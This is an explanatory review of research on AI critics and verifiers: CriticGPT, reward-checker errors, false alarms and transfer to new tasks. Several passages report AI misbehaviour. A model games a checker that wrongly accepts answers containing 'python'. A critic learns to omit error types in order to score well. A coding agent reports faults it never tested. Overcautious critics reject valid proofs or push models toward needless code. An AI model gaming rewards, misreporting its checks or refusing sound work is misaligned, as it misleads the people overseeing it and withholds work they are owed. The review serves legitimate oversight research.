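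On the researchers' larger set of 888 proofs, the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% with an analysis that agreed sufficiently with the expert's. It also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, often because it treated a minor issue, such as a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation, as a serious error.

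*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to images. Its critic can mark the faulty region of a picture instead of describing the fault in words. Training worked substantially better with marked regions when the verdict and the reason had separate objectives.

### Claims that come with evidence

A critic can also supply evidence that makes its claims easier to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it includes a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, and a checker upholds the claim within a fixed budget. Many of the vague logic errors that Jin and Chen collected would not meet this requirement.

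For code, a program can do some of the checking. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs the critic's suggested fix alongside the original program. The filter overturns the critic's rejection of the program if the two behave identically on every test input, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, which reduced the rate of such rejections from 12.5% to 8.6%. The share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

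A critic that can run code may not use that ability well. Farrag also tested a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that was allowed to run Python, and it rejected 18.2% of the correct programs it reviewed. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program, so it did not test whether the fault it reported existed.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Missing context can make sound code look faulty. For example, a function may appear to accept dangerous input when another file has already checked that input. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

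### When a comment is worth showing

Even a true comment takes time to read. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want their reviewer to show the findings that maximise this expected benefit:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Here is an example with invented numbers. A critic reports a possible bug and has a 60% chance of being right. Catching the bug now would save 60 minutes of later work, and checking the comment takes 5 minutes. A false alarm costs another 20 minutes, because the developer starts to change code that was fine. The expected benefit is:

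0.6 × 60 − 5 − 0.4 × 20 = 36 − 5 − 8 = 23 minutes

The comment is worth showing. With these numbers, showing it would break even at a probability of (5 + 20)/(60 + 20), or about 31%. The threshold is lower for a bug that would waste days of work. For a spelling mistake that would waste two minutes, no probability is high enough, because checking the comment takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

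The formula sets a different standard for each comment based on what is at stake, whereas λ in Force Sampling Beam Search rewards every quoted passage equally. However, the formula requires a good estimate of the chance that a comment is correct, and that chance depends on how common bugs are in the code under review.

If a reviewer is often wrong, developers may stop reading its comments and miss its correct warnings too. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that people would trust. Developers can adjust this balance with written instructions that range from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

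### Why training can tolerate more false alarms

When a critic's verdict serves as an automatic reward in training, nobody spends time checking each complaint or loses patience with the critic. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in such a critic, since it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Such a critic may also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the developer intended.

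Research on automatic checkers largely supports this view. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that reward answers during training. Suppose a checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If it wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, good answers earn 1 − b on average and bad ones earn a. The difference is:

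J = 1 − a − b

Because the training compares attempts, the model can still learn as long as good attempts tend to score higher than bad ones. If a checker randomly rejects 30% of good answers and never accepts a bad one, J is 0.7, and the model still improves, but more slowly.

In practice, wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections, although this formula treats them as equally harmful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs using deliberately unreliable checkers. With J fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With a reliable checker, it scored 20.8.

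The gap can be far larger if the model learns how to trigger a wrong acceptance, because wrong acceptances reward bad work and false alarms do not. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

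False alarms still do harm when they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a rule-based checker averaged 51.82, compared with 54.46 after researchers corrected the checker's wrong rejections. In another case, a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. A critic that always reports missing error handling could similarly teach a model to add needless checks to its programs. Trębacz and colleagues train their human-facing reviewer as a separate task partly because they worry about this kind of overcautious code.

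Most of this evidence comes from checkers that pass or fail answers in mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The evidence also doesn't show how many false alarms are acceptable when a critic helps people rate answers for RLHF. If raters often believe the same false complaint, the reward model may learn it as a rule.

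## Did CriticGPT find errors outside the data it was trained on?

CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, but it also found natural bugs in code and errors in answers to general questions. McAleese and colleagues reported both results in 2024, for a critic of the GPT-4 generation. The evidence on natural bugs is fairly good, but the evidence on general questions is harder to interpret because the published figures depend on how the researchers selected and reviewed the answers as well as on the critic itself.

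### From inserted bugs to detected bugs

To test CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs, the researchers used programming answers for which a rater, during ChatGPT's training, had given a low score and described a clear problem. The critics saw only the question and the answer, but the contractors who compared their critiques could also see the rater's description. These contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

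The published margins of error are 69% intervals, about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. The 95% intervals would be roughly 58 to 67% for the comparison with people and 57 to 69% for the comparison with ChatGPT, both still clearly above 50%.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The rate was lower on detected bugs, but CriticGPT wasn't necessarily worse at finding them. Detected bugs are easier for people, whose critiques of this code were more often comprehensive, so CriticGPT's critiques were compared with better human ones.

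Contractors took accuracy and brevity into account, so their preferences also don't measure how many errors a critique found. OpenAI partly attributes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. That can't explain its advantage over people, who produced far fewer of both than either model did.

The best evidence that CriticGPT's training carried over to natural bugs is a less prominent comparison with a model trained on different data. The ordinary ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so McAleese and colleagues trained another version on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with settings and an amount of training similar to CriticGPT's. They used the saved version of this model that found the most inserted bugs. CriticGPT still had higher precision and recall on detected bugs, even without its search step. The main remaining difference was the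 training data, so training on inserted bugs had apparently helped CriticGPT find natural ones.

### What the critic learned to leave out

The same training also narrowed what the critic reported. Without search, CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, but they don't list these types. They also used different measures for the two sets. For inserted bugs, they measured how often a critique mentioned the bug, and for detected bugs, how often raters called the critique comprehensive.

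The way contractors compared critiques suggests how this could happen. Suppose they often inserted loops that stop one step too early, but rarely inserted code that solves a different problem from the one the user described. Critiques that mention a faulty loop would often match the known bug and win the comparison, while critiques that mention a misread request would rarely match one, and raters might dismiss them as nitpicks. The reward model would learn this pattern, and the critic could raise its score by not mentioning misread requests. It would then look more precise on inserted bugs but miss a class of natural errors.

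In this sense, a critic learns what its training data treats as an error. The researchers may have strengthened this effect by using the share of inserted bugs that a critic mentioned as their main measure for most of the project. The search step, which forces the critic to comment on more passages, improved results on both sets of bugs, so the critic could probably still describe some of the errors it had learned to leave out.

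Other detectors' performance has dropped far more when they moved from inserted to natural errors. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a classifier to recognise functions that use the wrong variable. It was nearly perfect on inserted errors. On real errors from public projects, its precision fell by 7 percentage points and its recall by 56. When they also added correct code to match its share in real projects, precision was only 3%. They recommend training first on many inserted bugs, then on a few hundred real ones mixed with a lot of correct code.

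A model can miss natural errors even when the inserted errors it was trained on cover nearly all of them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested small models that learned to interrupt their own working when they recognised a mistake. For multiplication, the inserted errors included at least 95% of the exact mistakes that the models made naturally, but one model recognised 83% of inserted errors and 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, another model recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. The training data contained the right mistakes, but apparently not in the contexts where the models would make them. Reviewing someone else's answer is a different task, so these figures don't predict how large the gap would be for a critic.

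A closer comparison comes from mathematics, in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Tang, Li and colleagues had a model insert errors into correct solutions and write critiques of them, then trained a critic on the results. They scored critics by how often their critiques led to a correct solution. The original model scored 53.0%, and training on 170,000 examples with inserted errors reduced this to 49.0%. Another critic, trained on ordinary solutions by several models and critiques written by comparing each solution with a correct one, scored 58.3%. The inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and confused variables.

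People inserted the bugs in CriticGPT's training data and had to choose ones that an existing critic missed, so those bugs were probably more varied than the errors used to train the mathematics critic. This may be one reason CriticGPT improved on natural errors while the mathematics critic got worse. But CriticGPT also learned from ratings instead of imitation, and neither study separates the effects of these two differences.

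Inserted errors can also be easier to spot because they fit badly into the surrounding text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI peer reviewers on contradictions that a model inserted into research papers. People who read 50 of these passages judged that 34% did not follow coherently from one sentence to the next.

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors that resemble a model's usual mistakes. *SPC* (2025) describes such a method for step-by-step reasoning. One model changes a correct step into a wrong one and gets a reward if the critic misses the error, while the critic learns to catch these errors. As the critic improves, the other model has to make subtler errors.

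However, deliberate errors may still differ from accidental ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*, trained a model to write software tests that expose bugs. In one version, they asked another model to write faulty programs that would pass the current tests. In the other, they asked it for ordinary solutions and kept the faulty ones that passed. After training on the deliberate bugs, 32.7% of the tests were correct and exposed a fault, compared with 36.2% after training on the accidental ones. Accidental bugs are harder to collect, since most attempts don't produce a suitable one.

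### From code to general questions

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without its search step, on a large part of ChatGPT's training data. They used answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them to non-code tasks. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

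These answers are a useful test because one person had already missed any errors in them. Reviewers appear to have found a serious problem in about one in four flagged answers, while unaided second raters found one in about 17. The researchers mention hundreds of errors, so contractors must have reviewed at least 800 or so answers. With that many answers, chance would shift the 24% by only about three points in either direction.

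The general questions were not part of CriticGPT's critique training, but the underlying model had already been trained on such subjects. CriticGPT started from the same saved model as ChatGPT, and its reward model was also trained on as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the available compute allowed. The test therefore shows whether a model can apply what it learned from criticising code to subjects covered in its earlier training.

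Even this is uncertain, because the researchers do not report separate rates for code and other tasks. For example, the overall rate would be 24% if 40% of the flagged answers contained code and reviewers confirmed a serious problem in 45% of those but in only 10% of the rest. A 10% rate on answers without code would be much weaker evidence of transfer than a 24% rate.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The 24% comes from contractors who indicated whether a critique had found a serious problem, and it covers only answers that the critic flagged. The 6% comes from second raters who just rated the answer, and it covers "flawless" answers in general.

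### What the missing flag rate could change

McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of answers the critic flagged. This matters because flagged answers may have been worse than average before anyone read a critique.

Out of 10,000 "flawless" answers, unaided second raters would mark down 600 at the 6% rate. If the critic flagged all 600, unaided raters who read only the flagged answers would find the same 600 among fewer answers, so their rate would rise without any help from the critiques. The table shows the result for several assumed flag rates.

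| Share of answers flagged | Answers to review | Serious problems found at 24% | Highest rate that selection alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 240 | 60% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 600 | 24% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 1,920 | 7.5% |

If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, selection alone could account for the whole 24%. If it flagged half, even perfect selection would account for only 12 of the 24 percentage points, and the rest would have to come from reading the critiques or from differences between the two reviews. The true limits on selection are lower, because some of the 600 low ratings would reflect ordinary disagreement between raters, which no critic could predict.

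The flag rate also determines whether the critic finds more problems in total than second raters would. At a 10% flag rate, it would lead reviewers to 240 serious problems. Second raters would find 600 by reading everything, but they would need ten times as many reviews. At 80%, the critic would lead reviewers to 1,920 serious problems, but they would find nothing serious in more than 6,000 of their reviews.

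The rate might be high, because CriticGPT's training encouraged it to report problems, or low, because the version without search was the more cautious one. The researchers did not release the dataset, so outsiders cannot work out the rate.

### Separating selection, help and persuasion

A critic that can pick out bad answers on unfamiliar subjects saves reviewers time even if its comments are useless. But critique assistance is also meant to help reviewers see what is wrong with those answers.

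Reviewers may also have lowered a rating because a critique convinced them of a problem that didn't exist. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. The 24% depends on the reviewers' judgement, so it would include any such mistakes.

The published figures cover two of the groups in the following design. The other two would help separate the explanations.

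| Answers | What reviewers see | What the group measures | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random "flawless" answers | Answer only | How often a second rater disagrees anyway | 6% |
| Flagged answers | Answer only | The same, after the critic's selection | None |
| Flagged answers | Answer and critique | The combined effect of selection, help and persuasion | 24% |
| Answers that experts have confirmed as sound | Answer and a false critique | How often a false complaint persuades people | None |

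All reviewers should fill in the same form, and the researchers should assign answers and reviewers to the groups at random where possible. Experts who don't know which group an answer came from should then check the low ratings.

Suppose reviewers marked down 120 of 1,000 flagged answers without critiques and 240 of another 1,000 with them. Selection would explain the rise from 6% to 12%, and the critiques would explain the rise from 12% to 24%. If experts upheld 100 of the 120 low ratings and 180 of the 240, the critiques would have helped reviewers catch 80 more bad answers but also led them to mark down 40 more sound ones.

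*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses a similar design for a more subjective task, labeling quotations. A control group worked without AI suggestions, while other groups saw suggested labels as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as highlights already in place. A study of critics could vary the presentation in the same way to see whether people defer to a comment because of its source. But the experiment treated the control group's labels as correct, which would not work for "flawless" answers because unaided raters missed the errors in them.

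### Choosing which answers to recheck

McAleese and colleagues also used the reward model's critique scores to decide which "flawless" answers people should review first. When reviewers started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. The researchers do not say how large these improvements were.

Ranking critiques by score could make a critic useful even if it flags far too many answers. A team that can do only 500 reviews could take the 500 highest-scoring critiques out of several thousand. But a convincing false complaint may also score well, and the score may favour the kinds of error that were common among the inserted bugs.

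*RLTHF* (2025) provides stronger evidence for directing human effort with a reward model, though it does not use critiques. An AI system labelled which of two responses was better, and a reward model helped choose the 6 to 7% of examples that people labelled instead. Chatbots trained on the result did better than those trained with the same number of randomly chosen human labels, and better than those trained entirely on human labels. The comparison with random choice shows that the selection itself helped. McAleese and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for the final chatbot.

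### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

The code in these tests was short. Answers in the critic's training data averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and 95% had fewer than about 660. The critic could not look through a project with several files. McAleese and colleagues note that the setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 more than the agents they expected people to supervise later. In a separate test on hard competition problems, their critics did not significantly help people choose the correct program.

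The tests also concentrated on errors that a critic can point out in one place. OpenAI notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Inserted bugs may make this limitation worse. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White et al., 2025) compared bugs that a coding agent introduced on purpose with bugs it introduced by accident while adding a feature. The deliberate changes affected 1.3 files on average and the accidental ones 4.2. The mix of accidental bugs was also closer to that of human-made bugs, while the deliberate ones were mostly faulty record-keeping or unintended changes to shared data. Not all natural bugs are spread out, though. In a standard collection of real bugs that the researchers used for comparison, the average was only 1.2 files.

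McAleese and colleagues also list the rate of false and trivial complaints as a limit, because it was still high after training had reduced it. They suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than letting the model explain a problem over several exchanges. OpenAI adds that some answers may be so complex that even an expert with a critic could not judge them correctly.

The critic is meant to improve model training, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether it does, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. They assume that if contractors catch more bugs, their ratings will train a better model. They also point out that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases could make training worse.

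Later experiments measured the final model but used AI instead of human raters. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a chatbot trained with the improved critic scored 42.8 on a test of general instructions, compared with 40.5 for one whose critic had learned only from choices. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also uses a language model to judge the exchange between an answering model and its critic. These experiments show how critics can improve automatic training, but not whether human ratings train a better model when the raters have read critiques.

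## Do later critics transfer to tasks they were not trained on?

CriticGPT learned from human ratings, which are slow to collect and reflect only what raters notice. Since 2025, researchers have trained many critics on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and competitive programming, so nobody has to rate the critiques. These critics usually help on other tasks too, but often much less than on those they were trained on. In one test on real software work, a critic trained only on benchmarks did no better than guessing.

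### Rewarding a critique for its results

During training, an answering model attempts a problem and the critic critiques the attempt, usually with a verdict on whether the answer is right. The answering model then reads the critique and revises its answer. A program can check both the verdict and the revised answer, and researchers can reward the critic for either.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic on 18,820 programming problems with a method called CTRL. The critic first learns to imitate critiques written by a model that had seen each program's test results. It then trains without seeing those results, receiving a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the answering model solved 7.9% on its own, 8.4% after criticising its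 own work and 11.8% with the CTRL critic.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic* that training a critic to give correct verdicts does not ensure useful critiques. They trained a model to imitate critiques of mathematical solutions, keeping only those with the right verdict. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's verdict accuracy rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or gave advice too vague to act on.

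They therefore added reinforcement learning with a reward for both:

reward = V + λ × R

V is 1 if the critic's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. R is the share of revised answers that are correct, and it counts only when the critic has rightly rejected a wrong answer. The weight on R, λ, was 0 at first, because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, and 1 in the last stage of training. In that stage, if the critic rejects a wrong solution and three of the answering model's eight revisions are correct, the critic's reward is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. The reward is 1 for approving a correct solution and 0 for a wrong verdict.

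This formula slightly favours rejection. If a solution has a 45% chance of being wrong and three in eight revisions would succeed, rejecting it earns 0.45 × 1.375 = 0.62 on average, while approving it earns 0.55. A critic can therefore earn more by rejecting a solution that is more likely right than wrong, which could encourage false alarms.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a critic only for the revised answer causes other problems. With a simple reward for correct revisions, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the answering model to keep its original answers. With extra reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and caused the model to change more right answers to wrong ones. In each case the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

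Their solution is to train the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for correct verdicts. The second also rewards it for correct revisions, and helps preserve its judgement with a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier critic. With a small model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the full method raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.6%. Accuracy reached 45.9% without the second stage and 47.6% without the first.

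### From mathematics and code to other subjects

Xie and colleagues tested their code critic on JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The critic was trained on single programs, but here it had to choose the better of two answers. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though this score includes the coding questions. The critic could therefore still judge other subjects after specialising in code, but the result doesn't show how much the training helped, because the underlying model already knew something about those subjects.

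RefCritic gives clearer evidence because its critics were also tested before training. Tang and colleagues trained two critics on mathematics alone and paired each with the model it was built from. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the trained critics raised the weaker model's accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% and the stronger model's from 51.0% to 54.1%. With the untrained critics, accuracy rose to 20.9% and 52.4%. Training on mathematics therefore accounts for about two points in each case, roughly half of the total gain.

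On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, revising answers with the critique raised the stronger model's accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. Using the critic's verdicts to filter answers helped more. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, removed those the critic rejected, and took the most common remaining answer. This raised accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%, while filtering with the untrained model lowered it to 60.6%. One possible explanation is that a critic can notice a gap in an argument about chemistry without knowing enough chemistry to repair it.

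Xi and colleagues trained a critic on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on two others. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems similar to some of the training problems, the critic raised a model's accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, where questions require theorems from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance, accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%. With a critic trained only to imitate other critiques, accuracy reached 20.5%, so the further training accounted for just under half of the gain.

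### Better answers despite poor verdicts

A different answering model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, improved much more on TheoremQA. Its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4% with the same kind of critic. Yet only 51.1% of the critic's verdicts were right, compared with 93.0% on familiar mathematics problems. The table compares this model with a larger one that does not reason at such length.

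| Answering model | Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | None | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation only | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Critique-RL | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | None | None | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Imitation only | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critique-RL | 46.6% | 23.5% |

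These figures are compatible because a revision can help even if the critic misjudges many answers. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that stay right, and f the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes. Then:

accuracy after revision = a × k + (1 − a) × f

For the smaller model, a is 0.216. If the model keeps all its right answers, it has to fix only about 11% of its wrong ones to reach 30.4%. If it changes one in ten of its right answers to a wrong one, it has to fix about 14%. To reach 51.1% correct verdicts, the critic must have recognised at least 38% of the wrong answers, which is more than the model had to fix in either case.

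But the critic that had only imitated other critiques was almost as useful, although its verdicts were right only 24.4% of the time. A critic that approved every answer would have scored 21.6%, so this one probably approved most answers, including most of the wrong ones. The answering model's accuracy still rose by about 8 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on correct verdicts. The model may have benefited from a second attempt, or from useful remarks in critiques that reached the wrong conclusion. Xi and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving the model a second attempt without a critique, but they report no such comparison for this test.

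The results differed for the larger model. The imitation critic hardly helped it, while the Critique-RL critic raised its accuracy by 2.1 points. A second attempt apparently helped this model little, and the gain may have come from more accurate verdicts.

A verdict accuracy of 51% would be little help to a person judging the answers. Rejecting every answer unread would be more accurate, since 78% of the smaller model's answers were wrong. On familiar problems, the critic's 93% accuracy is only about 8 percentage points better than approving every answer, because the answering model solved 84.6% of those problems by itself.

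### Other programming languages

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for coding agents, which are models that work through a software task in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, points out any serious mistakes and suggests a general direction. It learned by imitating critiques from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Python tasks.

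On 500 other Python tasks, the critic raised the success rate of one agent from 20.0% to 25.2% and of another from 8.8% to 13.8%. On 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, the first agent improved from 9.7% to 11.7% and the second from 1.3% to 3.3%, so each solved six more tasks. Elsewhere in the same work, the researchers report gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages, which doesn't match these results.

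A difference of six tasks could easily be partly due to chance. The experiment in other languages also has no untrained critic for comparison. On the Python tasks, an untrained critic of the same size raised success by only about one point, so training probably mattered in the other languages too, but this is an assumption.

The result is still plausible because many of the mistakes have little to do with the programming language. An agent may repeat a failing command, rely on a guess that it never tested, or run out of steps before submitting its work. A critic can recognise these mistakes from the agent's behaviour. It would probably have more trouble with, for example, an error that depends on how a particular language handles memory.

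### Critics for agents on new kinds of task

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (October 2026). Their method, Caddie, trains a small critic to advise an agent while it works. They stop the agent at a random step and have the critic write 16 critiques. The agent continues from the same point with each one, and a critique earns a reward if the agent succeeds.

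The researchers trained critics on MuSiQue, whose questions require an agent to combine facts from several passages. They trained one critic with an agent that searched 20 supplied passages, and another with an agent that searched Wikipedia. They then tested both critics on harder web research and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent has to talk to the customer, follow company rules and make changes such as cancelling an order. The tests used two agents, only one of which had been used in training.

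| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained on supplied passages | Trained on Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, web research | 27.0% | 28.9% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 44.7% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, web research | 48.8% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shop | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
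| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The agents did better with a trained critic in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The critic trained with Wikipedia search also beat its untrained version in all six settings, so the training itself seems to have helped on new tasks. But several gains are within the margin of error, which reflects only variation between repeated runs. The airline test had just 20 tasks and the shop test 40, so a different selection of tasks could have changed the results more than a repeated run would.

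The critic's advice changed with the task. In web research, it mostly told the agent to search for something specific or to stop and answer. In customer service, it more often told the agent to check a record, ask the customer or make a change. The two agents also needed different help. The smaller one tended to answer before it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice to search. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, so advice to search more could distract it.

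A critic's success on its training task did not predict how well it would transfer. The critic trained on supplied passages raised the small agent's success by 25 points on that task, but by an average of 2.4 points across the six new settings. The critic trained with Wikipedia search raised it by 11 points on its training task and an average of 4.9 points on the new ones. Searching all of Wikipedia is more like the messy new tasks, which may explain the difference, although a comparison of two critics is weak evidence.

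### When the standard of success changes

All these critics were trained on tasks with a clear correct answer or outcome, and the new tasks used to test them had one too. Real work can be judged by other standards. A program that passes all its tests can still be hard to maintain, or can solve a slightly different problem from the one the user had in mind.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested this with records of people using a coding agent. Their critic reads a record of the agent's work and gives a score predicting whether it succeeded, without a written critique. For real work, their main measure of success was "code survival", or how much of the agent's code remained in the final version the project accepted. This measure is imperfect, since people can keep bad code or replace good code, and it was available for only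 about 4% of the records.

The researchers measured how often a critic scored successful work higher than unsuccessful work. Guessing would score 0.50. They also had critics choose the best of eight attempts at tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. For this test they used the 148 tasks on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed.

| Critic's training | Ranking of real work by code survival | Success rate of the chosen attempt |
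|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Outcomes of real work added | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Outcomes and 24 kinds of behaviour added | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark tasks was no better than guessing on real work. In a similar test that counted work as successful if the project accepted the proposed change, it scored 0.48. Different behaviour also seems to predict success in the two settings. On benchmarks, faults such as insufficient testing or an incomplete solution were associated with success rates 15 to 21 points lower. In real work, their effects were smaller and less consistent. One of the clearer warning signs there was a user asking the agent to undo its changes.

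The same critic chose worse than chance on SWE-bench, although it had trained on tasks from a similar benchmark. The attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When choosing among four attempts by Sonnet, the critic did 3.9 points better than chance, but among four by Opus it did 8.8 points worse. It may have learned signs of success specific to certain models.

A critic trained only on real outcomes did 7.0 points better than chance with Sonnet and 8.1 points worse with Opus. Results were more consistent when the critic also had to predict 24 kinds of behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user's intention, repeating a failed action or skipping tests. It then beat chance by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. A stronger model had labelled these behaviours in all the records, so the critic could also learn from records with no known outcome, which were the large majority.

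Whether behaviour labels helped the critic transfer depended on what it was trained to predict. When the researchers had it predict the exact share of surviving code instead of success or failure, it again did worse than chance at choosing attempts, even with the labels. When they defined success as an accepted change, adding the labels improved its choices on SWE-bench but made it worse at ranking real work.

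### Written reasoning and bare scores

A model that outputs only a score has to make its whole assessment in one pass, which limits how much computation it can do, however hard the problem is. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can use the result of each step in the next.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on a related task. Its critics read part of a model's solution to a mathematics problem and estimate the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Reinforcement learning can use these estimates to work out which steps helped. The critics do not explain errors, but they need to detect when a solution has gone wrong.

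Shan and colleagues trained score-only critics of several sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times each. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied sharply between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The alternative critic reasons in text before giving a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Its accuracy improved more with size and varied less between runs. The researchers also report that it generalised better to inputs unlike its training data.

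They give a theoretical reason for the difference. For some problems, computing the chance of success can be as hard as anything an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most theorists believe that a single pass through a model of this type cannot perform all such computations, even if the model is very large. Writing out enough steps would make them possible. This argument concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that estimating progress on a typical mathematics problem is that difficult, but the experiment with different sizes is consistent with the argument.

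Reasoning improved the critic's estimates, and adding the answering model's size and recent success rate to the prompt improved them further. Even GPT-5 made poor estimates when it had too little information about the model it was assessing, because the chance of finishing a solution depends on which model is writing it. A critic that only judges whether a finished answer is correct doesn't have this problem.

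Written reasoning can also be superficial, as Tang and colleagues found with their imitation critics. After reinforcement learning, one of their models wrote critiques of about 3,500 tokens, up from 500, and both its verdicts and its advice improved. Wang and colleagues' score-only critic became more reliable once it had to predict specific faults. Both changes encouraged each critic to examine what was wrong with the work instead of relying on signs that usually accompany failure. This may matter more for transfer than whether the critic writes text, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

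### What seems to predict transfer

The next table compares how much several critics helped on tasks like those they were trained on and on new tasks. Each row uses one answering model or agent, and gains are in percentage points over that model or agent without a critic. The tasks differ in difficulty, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Critic | Familiar task | Gain | New task | Gain |
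|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCritic | Competition mathematics | 7.2 | Programming | 3.1 |
| RefCritic | Competition mathematics | 7.2 | Science questions | 0.6 |
| Critique-RL | Competition mathematics | 12.7 | Arithmetic word problems | 9.4 |
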